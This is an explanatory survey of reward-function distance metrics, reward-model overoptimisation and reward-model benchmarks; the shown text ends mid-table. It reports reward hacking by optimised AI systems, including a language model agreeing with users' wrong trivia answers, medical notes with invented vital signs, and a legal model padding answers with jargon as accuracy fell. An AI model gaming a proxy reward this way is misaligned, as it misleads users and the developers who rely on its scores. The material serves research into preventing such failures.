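EPIC ignores differences in scale and potential shaping, but reward functions can also differ in a third way that doesn't affect how they rank policies. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, a family of distances that ignore all three kinds of difference. They proved that these distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, and that both bounds rise with the distance.

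### Which reward functions are equivalent

The third kind of difference involves actions with uncertain results. Suppose pressing a button turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 for red and 0 for green, and another gives 2 for either. No policy can affect the colour, so pressing the button is worth 2 on average under both. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states s′ without changing the average for any action in any state. The term also covers any change to the reward for impossible steps, which have no weight in the average.

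Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Whether two reward functions are equivalent in this way depends on the environment. For example, if the red light came on 75% of the time, pressing the button would be worth 3 under the first reward function and 2 under the second. EPIC doesn't use the environment's probabilities, so it can't detect this kind of equivalence.

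Ranking all policies alike is stricter than having the same best policy, the similarity Wulfe and colleagues wanted DARD to capture. In the running example, Ordering 2 puts the right option first but isn't equivalent to the true ranking because it reverses B and C.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

The first step in computing a STARC metric is to replace each reward function with a canonical form, which is the same for all reward functions that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. One way to do this is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

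c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is a random next state, drawn with the environment's probabilities for action a in state s. V(s) is the discounted reward that some fixed policy earns on average from state s onwards. Any policy works if it is the same for both reward functions.

Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution, and the two V terms remove shaping. For example, the robot from the previous section earns 1 for every step that ends in the right room, with γ = 0.5. If it moves at random, it earns 0.5 per step on average, so V is 1 in both rooms. The canonical value of moving from left to right is 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Shaping with a potential of 4 in the right room raises the reward for that step to 3 and lowers V in the right room to −3, so the canonical value stays at 3 − 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5.

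The second step divides each canonical reward by its size, so that scale no longer matters. The size can be the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared values), the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), or the gap in value between the best and worst policies. If all policies earn the same, the canonical reward is zero everywhere and the step leaves it unchanged.

The third step measures the distance between the two results, again using any norm. Skalse and Abate's standard version takes half the straight-line distance, so it ranges from 0 to 1, like the EPIC distance. The canonical form in this version is the shortest equivalent reward function. This form is convenient for proofs but takes a lot of computation, so VAL is more useful in practice.

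In the running example, VAL with a random policy just subtracts the average score. Dividing by length then gives the following values.

| Scores | A | B | C | Distance from truth | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 0.47 | 0.34 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordering 1 | 0.34 | 0.47 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Ordering 2 | 0.47 | −0.81 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The distances equal EPIC's because there is only one situation and each choice has a certain result. The worst-case regrets are the ones from the first section, for a switch from A to a mixture of B and C under Ordering 1, and from a mixture of A and B to C under Ordering 2.

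### Soundness and completeness

Let J₁ and J₂ be the values of policies under a true reward R₁ and a wrong reward R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the true value lost by switching from π₁ to π₂ when the switch doesn't lower the score under the wrong reward. Soundness therefore means a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the range of the true reward.

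A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies has J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness rules out false alarms, in which the distance is large but no approved switch does much harm. Its full definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if each reward gives all policies the same value. If W is the worst-case regret as a share of the range, soundness and completeness together mean that L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete.

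The proof of soundness starts from the fact that two close standardised rewards give every policy similar values. If no policy's value differs by more than ε between them, then switching policies without lowering value under one reward can lower it by at most 2ε under the other. The rest of the proof converts this loss back to the scale of the original reward.

The argument for completeness is geometric. We can describe a policy by how often it makes each transition, giving later steps less weight. Its value is the sum of each transition's frequency times its reward, so each reward function defines a direction in which policies get better. If two reward functions define different directions, we can move at right angles to the wrong one, which leaves the wrong score unchanged while the true value falls. The larger the angle between the two directions, the more true value we lose. Both switches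 in the running example are moves of this kind, since the wrong score stays at 9.

These results also imply that any two sound and complete distances, including any two STARC metrics, are within a constant factor of each other. If d and d′ are two such distances, then L × d ≤ W ≤ U′ × d′, so d is at most U′/L times d′. Swapping d and d′ gives the bound in the other direction. Because d is symmetric, the worst-case regret of using R₂ in place of R₁ is also at most U/L times that of using R₁ in place of R₂.

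How tightly the distance bounds worst-case regret depends on the constants L and U. For a single choice among three options, with lotteries allowed, the best possible constants for the standard version are L = 1 and U = 2.31. Ordering 1's distance of 0.09 then guarantees a worst-case regret between 0.09 and 0.21, and the actual figure is 0.19. With 100 options, U rises to about 14, so a distance of 0.09 no longer limits how large the regret can be. The theorems prove only that the constants exist for each environment, and in a large environment they could be far apart.

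### Why EPIC's bound is not enough

EPIC also has a regret bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to any switch to a policy that scores higher under the wrong reward. But they also prove that EPIC isn't sound. Both results can hold because EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the raw reward, ‖R₁‖₂, instead of the range of policy values. The raw reward can be very large even when the choice of policy barely affects the value.

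Potential shaping can inflate the raw reward in this way, but measuring the size of EPIC's canonical form instead would easily fix that. S′-redistribution is harder to fix because it can inflate the canonical form as well.

For example, suppose an agent presses a green or a red button in every round, and a fair coin then determines the next state. The true reward is 10 for heads and −10 for tails, plus 1 for green or minus 1 for red. The wrong reward swaps the values for green and red. The agent can't influence the coin, so only its button presses affect how well a policy does, and the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite order. Yet the EPIC distance is only 0.10, because the coin accounts for most of the reward. If the coin rewards are raised to 100 and −100, the distance falls to 0.01.

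EPIC's bound holds throughout but doesn't shrink, because the size of the reward grows exactly as fast as the distance falls, and their product is always 1. STARC averages over the coin first, which leaves 1 for green and −1 for red under the true reward, and the reverse under the wrong one. Its standard distance is therefore 1. DARD also uses the coin's probabilities, but only to remove shaping, so its distance is 0.10, the same as EPIC's.

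EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank policies the same way. Suppose both give nothing except when an agent chooses one particular action in one particular state. The first gives 1 if that action leads to one next state and 0.01 if it leads to another, and the second swaps the two amounts. Both rank policies by how often and how soon they choose that action, whatever the environment's probabilities are, but the EPIC distance between them is positive.

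DARD has the same weakness when some steps are impossible. In Skalse and colleagues' example, an agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does. Two reward functions that differ only on steps outside the cycle are equivalent, but DARD gives them a nonzero distance.

EPIC's advantage is that its bound for all policies holds in every environment with the same constant, whereas a STARC distance applies only to the environment used to compute it. Someone who doesn't yet know where a reward function will be used may therefore prefer EPIC, as long as the raw reward isn't much larger than the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

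### Correlation with regret in random environments

To test the distances, the researchers generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Independently generated rewards are nearly always unrelated, so the researchers created intermediate rewards between the two in each original pair to get a range of distances. They then calculated how strongly each of 223 measures correlated with regret.

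| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between raw rewards | 0.304 |
| The same after dividing each reward by its length | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL and L2 norms | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL and L1 norms | 0.873 |

With the same norms, VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations, but the highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure that isn't a STARC metric. It uses the V terms to remove shaping and weights each transition by its probability when measuring distance, rather than averaging over next states. This weighting also reduces the influence of unlikely steps. A version of DARD with L1 norms and the same weighting reached 0.861.

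In this test, the researchers measured regret using only the best policy for each reward function and averaged the losses in the two directions, whereas the theorems concern worst-case regret. The test therefore shows that STARC predicts this averaged loss, but it doesn't show how tight the bounds are. The way the researchers generated rewards probably also favours VAL. They drew a separate random number for every combination of state, action and next state, so much of the difference between two rewards disappears when we average over next states.

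The choice of norm mattered a great deal. Correlations for the STARC metrics tested ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, though all are equivalent up to constants. The STARC metric with the lowest correlation did worse than the original EPIC. Equivalence is therefore not enough to decide which STARC metric to use, and Skalse and colleagues describe their evidence on this as indicative rather than conclusive.

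### Estimating the distance in a robot task

The researchers also tried STARC on Reacher, a simulated task in which a robot arm should touch a target. Reacher has infinitely many states, so they trained a neural network to estimate V for a random policy and sampled transitions to estimate the rest. They used the full straight-line distance instead of half of it, so distances run from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart.

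| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| Extra reward for approaching a second, less important target | 1.26 | Not known |
| Random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly but are inaccurate. Two equivalent rewards came out 0.90 apart. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise that adds to the distance instead of averaging out, and argue that it matters little for ranking the rewards. But noise makes any two rewards look less related than they are, which pulls small distances up and large ones down towards 1.41. This would also explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low. With this much noise, a reward function with one fairly small flaw looks almost as bad as a random one, and no estimate is small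 enough to guarantee low regret.

The theorems also don't cover Reacher, because they assume finitely many states and actions. The proofs rely on any two norms on a finite-dimensional space being within a constant factor of each other. This isn't true of functions on a continuous space, so extending the guarantees would need a different argument.

Not knowing the environment's transition probabilities is less of an obstacle, because VAL only requires sampling what happens after each action. If a reward function will be used in a new environment, Skalse and colleagues recommend evaluating it with samples from that environment instead of the training environment, though this requires access to the new environment.

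### A worst case that training may never reach

The guarantee covers every switch that is acceptable under the wrong reward, but training makes only some of those switches. If all three options are available and an agent picks the one that scores highest under Ordering 2, it takes A and loses nothing. The worst-case regret of 0.99 applies to an agent that switches from a mixture of A and B to C and stops there. This is possible if training ends early, since C scores 9 out of 10 under Ordering 2, but a thorough search would find A.

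*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* contains some evidence that a reward function's distance from a reference reward can fail to predict how well the trained policy performs. For reward functions written by language models, the correlation between EPIC distance from the reference and the rank of the trained policy's benchmark score was −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on other simulated robots. On individual tasks it was as strong as 0.4 in either direction. The study compared only the best reward function from each round of revision, and measured distances only on transitions from a competent policy. It shows that a reward function can lead to good policies without getting closer to the reference, but it doesn't test STARC.

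Whether the worst case is the right standard depends on how developers will use the reward function. If they will train one policy and test it thoroughly before use, they can measure its regret directly. A guarantee that covers all policies is more useful if they don't know how far optimisation will go or which policy it will start from. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

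### Errors in inverse reinforcement learning

STARC has so far been most useful in theory, where researchers can use exact distances instead of estimates. Skalse and Abate applied it to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. The inference requires a model of how people act on their preferences. One common model assumes that people always act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes.

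If people are Boltzmann-rational, and the learner knows their discount factor and the environment's dynamics, their behaviour is enough to recover a reward function at STARC distance zero from the true one. Optimal behaviour generally isn't enough, because someone who always takes A never reveals whether they prefer B to C.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what happens if the model of behaviour is slightly wrong. They use STARC because EPIC would make even a correct model appear inaccurate. S′-redistribution can produce two reward functions that are almost 1 apart under EPIC, even though they lead to the same behaviour and are equally good to optimise.

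They prove that if the learner assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect the next state. For example, a person can go straight to a destination or stop at a café on the way. We can change any reward function by adding 900 for going to the café and subtracting 1,000 for the step after it. With a discount factor of 0.90, these changes cancel, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. With a factor of 0.91, they lower the value of the detour by 10. A learner that assumes 0.90 can't distinguish the original reward function from the changed one, but at 0.91 the two may rank the routes in opposite order.

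The same limit applies if the learner is wrong about the environment's dynamics. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which an agent that tries to move right slips diagonally up or down two-thirds of the time. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, while another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns 1 on average under both. Without slipping, the second penalises moving right.

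Small errors in the observed behaviour can be worse still. Under Boltzmann rationality, or any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, no distance below 1 can be guaranteed. A tiny reward and its negative both lead to almost random behaviour, so a slight change in behaviour can make one look like the other. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because adding the same large shaping term to both makes them large without changing behaviour. Under Boltzmann rationality, though, the learner can safely be wrong about how often people make mistakes, because this affects only the scale of the inferred reward.

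Under Skalse and Abate's formula, unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the standardised rewards. A distance of 0.5 is still a serious error, but a less extreme one than they suggest when they describe it as nearly unrelated.

The results also cover every reward function, including implausible ones. In the café example, the reward function needs offsetting terms of 900 and −1,000 to shift the choice by 10. A learner that favours simple or moderate rewards would be unlikely to infer that function. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards might restore a guarantee, provided the true reward is still in the set.

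## Low average error with high regret

A STARC distance covers every policy an agent might adopt, but computing it requires the true reward throughout the environment. Developers who train a reward model on human judgments usually take the simpler step of measuring its average error on a sample of data. For language models, the sample often consists of answers written by the language model before it is trained on the reward model. That training changes which answers the language model gives, so a reward model can be accurate on the sample and still lead to high regret, a problem we can call error-regret mismatch.

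### One rare, overrated answer

Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question, and their true values are those in the running example (A = 10, B = 9 and C = 0). It gives A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. A reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C 11 instead of 0. Because C is rare, the average error is only 0.011 and the average squared error is 0.121. Mirage, the reward function designed to defeat EPIC, similarly overrated a rare outcome.

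Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to optimise against a reward model. It generates N answers from the language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

| N | Chance of picking C | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.50 | 9.49 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 9.99 | 9.92 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.10 | 9.05 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10.63 | 3.68 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 11.00 | 0.00 |

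The true value is highest at six samples. From 53 samples on, it is lower than with no selection, although the score keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

They also present a theorem that the true value under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N increases. This would make the best N easy to find, but the theorem needs an extra condition. Suppose we add a fourth answer that is worth 10, scores 12 and appears once in a million samples. The true value then rises, falls almost to zero as best-of-N picks C more often, and rises again to 10 once N is in the millions. The theorem holds if true value rises and then falls at most once as the score increases.

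### How small the error has to be

Let p be the share of C in the data. A policy that maximises the score will choose C over A only if the reward model misjudges the gap between them by at least 10 points. If C is rare, this adds at least about 100p to the average squared error, so an error well below 100p rules out the switch to C. That threshold is about 0.1 if C makes up a thousandth of the data and 0.0001 if it makes up a millionth.

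We can call a data distribution safe at a given error level if no reward model with an average error that small can lead to a large loss. Any distribution that includes all three answers is safe if the error is small enough. But at any fixed error level above zero, a distribution is unsafe if C is rare enough.

More generally, if a policy makes no answer more than k times as likely as it is in the data, the average squared error on the policy's answers is at most k times the average squared error on the data, and their average error is at most the square root of that product. A policy that always gives C makes it 1,000 times as likely, and √(1,000 × 0.121) is 11, exactly the error on C. How much harm a given average error can do therefore depends on how far the optimiser moves from the distribution on which the error was measured.

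Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on its regret with two main terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because more samples give a better chance of finding a good answer. The other grows as √(N × average squared error). They also construct cases in which the regret grows at about that rate, even though the original model often gives good answers.

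A better selection method can't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues define a good policy's coverage coefficient as the average, over the answers it gives, of how many times more likely it is to give each answer than the original model is. They prove that for any method there is a case in which it loses at least a quarter of √(coverage coefficient × average squared error). If the best answer makes up a thousandth of the original model's output, a policy that always gives that answer has a coverage coefficient of 1,000. With an average squared error of 0.121, the loss is then at least 2.75.

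### What a penalty changes

Developers usually limit how far training moves a language model by penalising its KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

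Huang and colleagues instead use a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which depends on the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. The factor then grows only linearly above a cutoff score. In the example, the best penalty strength gives a true value of 9.76 with KL and 9.96 with χ², compared with 9.92 for the best N. If the penalty is too weak, both policies choose C.

The researchers tested a selection method based on the χ² penalty on mathematics and science questions. With 8,192 samples and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6% relative to the original model, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model, both raised it by about 12%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. They also tuned the strength of the χ² penalty but not N, which favours their method.

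A KL penalty can fail completely when very large errors are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose an answer that appears once in a million samples has a score of 10,000 and no true value. A policy that gives this answer 0.1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.006. Policies that favor even more extreme answers can raise the average score without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero and the true value stays where it was.

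If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a KL penalty is enough, and weakening it raises the true value without limit. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models scored unusually high, and calculated that producing the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 for a gain of less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of true value.

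### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the fact that a proxy is accurate only on familiar behaviour. Familiar behaviour here means that of a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

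The first condition excludes reward functions that were never sensible, such as the negative of the true reward. The second means that a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars are supposed to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed, which goes with short commutes in ordinary traffic. When the researchers optimised for speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited.

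Their main theorem limits how much true reward a policy can lose. Let r be the correlation, and let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the ratio of each state-action pair's new frequency to its old frequency, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.80. Always choosing A doubles its frequency, so χ² is 1, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.29 units of true value. The actual gain is 0.51. With the same correlation, always choosing C gives a χ² of 999, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 11.4. The actual loss is 9.49.

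Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. This leads to a tighter bound:

r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For the policy that always chooses C, this bound allows a loss of 9.49, which equals the actual loss. Neither bound applies if the new policy does something the reference policy never does. In that case, the correlation doesn't limit how low the true reward could be.

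Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising a policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy over the states and actions it visits, instead of comparing only the actions it chooses in each state. Small differences in actions can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

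The experiments tested different penalties in five environments. In the language-model test, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. Higher numbers in the table are better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
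| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimisation made every policy worse than its reference, even though every proxy correlated positively with the true reward. The χ² penalty prevented this in all five cases. However, these results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers picked by looking at the true reward. For the language model, the advantage of χ² over KL is also smaller than the variation between training runs.

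### The angle between two rewards

The correlation in these results depends on the reference policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the angle between two reward functions as a distance, which doesn't depend on a reference policy. This angle is a STARC metric that treats each reward function's canonical form as an arrow pointing towards better policies.

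In the running example, the angle from the true utilities is 10° for Ordering 1 and 110° for Ordering 2. For the reward model that overrates C, it is 145°, despite the correlation of 0.80. The angle shows the error because it gives C as much weight as the other answers. But computing it requires C's true utility, and a sample of the model's answers would rarely include C.

Even when the angle is small, more optimisation can lower the true value. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose an agent starts by choosing among A, B and C at random, then raises its score under Ordering 1 by the steepest route. It first moves probability from C to both A and B, which raises the true value from 6.33 to 9.47. Once C's probability reaches zero, the agent can raise its score only by moving probability from A to B, and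 the true value falls to 9.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the general case in the same way. The possible policies, described by how often they visit each state and action, form a solid with flat faces. If the angle is below 90°, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A drop is less likely when the angle is small, and more likely late in training, after several turns.

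They found such drops in 19.3% of 30,400 runs on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. The proxies were mixtures of the true reward and a second random reward, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real systems would be affected. A drop also isn't necessarily reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. For example, the agent with Ordering 1 ends at 9, well above where it started.

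If we know that the angle is at most θ, we can avoid any drop in true reward by stopping when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's arrow. For Ordering 1, this threshold is 1.41. The agent gains 7.79 per unit until C's probability reaches zero and 0.71 after that, so it stops when C's probability reaches zero, which is exactly the right point.

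The rule also stops agents that should continue. If B were worth 10 and A 9, stopping there would lose 0.47. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may not prevent the drop.

In some environments, even a tiny angle can lead to high regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one with three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a goal state worth a large amount. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and must wait there a long time.

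Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait is about 100 steps, so going round the cycle earns about 1 per step. If the proxy differs only in giving the intermediate step 5, the angle between the two rewards is 3°, because the goal dominates the comparison even though no policy can visit it often. But under the proxy, an agent can earn 5 per step by staying at the intermediate step forever, which has a true value of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues show that reward learning can produce this mistake when people choose a step for what it leads to and the learner treats it as valuable in itself.

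### Tests on language models

Researchers often study this problem by using a large reward model in place of human judgment, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits the method to Leo Gao and colleagues. They found that true reward typically rose and then fell, and that larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) directly measured the accuracy of a model trained for legal reasoning. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, while the model's answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%.

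The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, but this is probably an average per token, because a KL that small over whole answers would have limited the drop in accuracy between those steps to about 8 points. The harm therefore probably came with a much larger shift over whole answers. The proxy was also poor, since its correlation with the true reward stayed near zero during training.

If the errors that matter are rare in the original model's answers, labeling more of those answers is an inefficient way to find them. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the answers to label from a different distribution, which they call the envelope. For each answer, they find the highest probability it could have after training on any of a range of corrected reward models, and they sample answers in proportion to that probability.

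In one test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. It agreed with the user 3.1% of the time. Optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. The researchers then corrected the judge's scores on labelled answers and optimised again. With 256 labels on the model's own answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because almost all the labels were on correct answers. With 256 labels on answers from the envelope, it was 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 samples from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the model.

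The second test was writing medical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the original model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%. A stronger language model, rather than doctors, labelled the notes, so any errors the two models share would not show up in the results.

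## Pairwise accuracy in reward-model benchmarks

The reward model that overrated C in the previous section had a small average error. Developers usually can't calculate average error because they have no true values to compare the scores with. Instead, they rely on pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks the same way as the reference labels. Public leaderboards list this score for many reward models, and developers use the leaderboards to decide which model to train with.

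### What the score counts

A benchmark item has a prompt, a preferred answer and one or more rejected answers. The reward model scores each answer, and it gets a pair right if the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) defines accuracy A as the probability that the model gets a pair right when the pair is drawn at random from a stated distribution. It also defines a centred version, 2A − 1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing.

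If a reward model gets P pairs right and Q wrong, with no ties, its accuracy A is P/(P + Q). Centring this gives 2A − 1 = (P − Q)/(P + Q), which is Kendall's tau. An accuracy of 72% is therefore a tau of 0.44. The only difference from the earlier uses of tau is that a benchmark includes only pairs its designers picked, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

Their choice of pairs can decide which reward model wins. Suppose A, B and C from the running example are answers to a prompt.

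| Pairs in the benchmark | Accuracy, Ordering 1 (B, A, C) | Accuracy, Ordering 2 (A, C, B) |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 67% | 67% |
| The best answer against each of the others | 50% | 100% |
| Acceptable answers (A and B) against the bad one (C) | 100% | 50% |

Ordering 1 has the lower average loss over the four menus, but it scores higher only if the designers treat A and B as equally acceptable.

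The precision of an accuracy estimate also depends on the number of pairs. Li calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and that 4,612 are enough for 2 points. Many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard are smaller than 2 points.

### Why benchmarks rarely use EPIC or STARC

EPIC and STARC need a true reward function, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers mostly use reward models when they don't have a true reward function.

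Scores for different prompts also have no common zero. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score on one prompt changes neither the training loss nor any choice of answer. But it can sharply lower a correlation pooled over prompts. For example, if two prompts each have answers with true values of 10, 9 and 0, a reward model might score the first prompt's answers correctly and add 100 to each score on the second. It would still rank every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly, but the pooled correlation with the true values would be only 0.09.

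EPIC's canonical form would remove this offset by subtracting each prompt's average score, but it would still need the true scores. Ranks within each prompt avoid both problems. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used these ranks to compare how different reward models treat the same texts, because the models' score ranges vary widely.

### How RewardBench 2 works

The original RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, gave reward models two answers per prompt. It became the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and the best models scored close to the maximum. RewardBench 2 is harder, and scores on it average about 20 points lower.

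RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished language models, so a reward model could appear to predict results on those tests partly because it had been exposed to the same material.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers |
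|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, some of them planted |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | They reach the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They help with a request that the model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, but several other answers are right |

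In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and a reward model gets credit only if it scores the good answer highest. Random guessing scores 25%. This accuracy metric is closer to the choice-based distances than to Kendall's, because it tests only whether the reward model picks the best option from a menu of four, not how it ranks the other three.

Ties is the only domain that takes the size of the scores into account. One of its prompts, "Name a color of the rainbow", has seven right answers, and a reward model should score all of them above any wrong one. Part of the credit also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If A and B are both right, the first agent in the running example (9, 10 and 0) easily meets this condition, with a gap of 9 and a spread of 1.

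The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a prompt in Ties counts nearly five times as much as one in Focus. This average weights some situations more than others, as the distributions over menus do in the choice-based distances. A developer whose users rarely ask questions with several right answers, like those in Ties, may want different weights.

### A good guide to selection

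Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in best-of-N sampling. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, to generate 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each question, each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

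Part of this strong result comes from the choice of language model. With stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were already correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. Sixteen samples is also fairly light optimisation, and in the previous section a rare, overrated answer caused large harm only with many more samples.

### A weaker guide to training

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows five of the 17 reward models. Some started from a Tulu model and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another fine-tune of the same underlying model. The Tulu preference data use the same prompts as the PPO training, while the Skywork data come from elsewhere.

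| Starting model and preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
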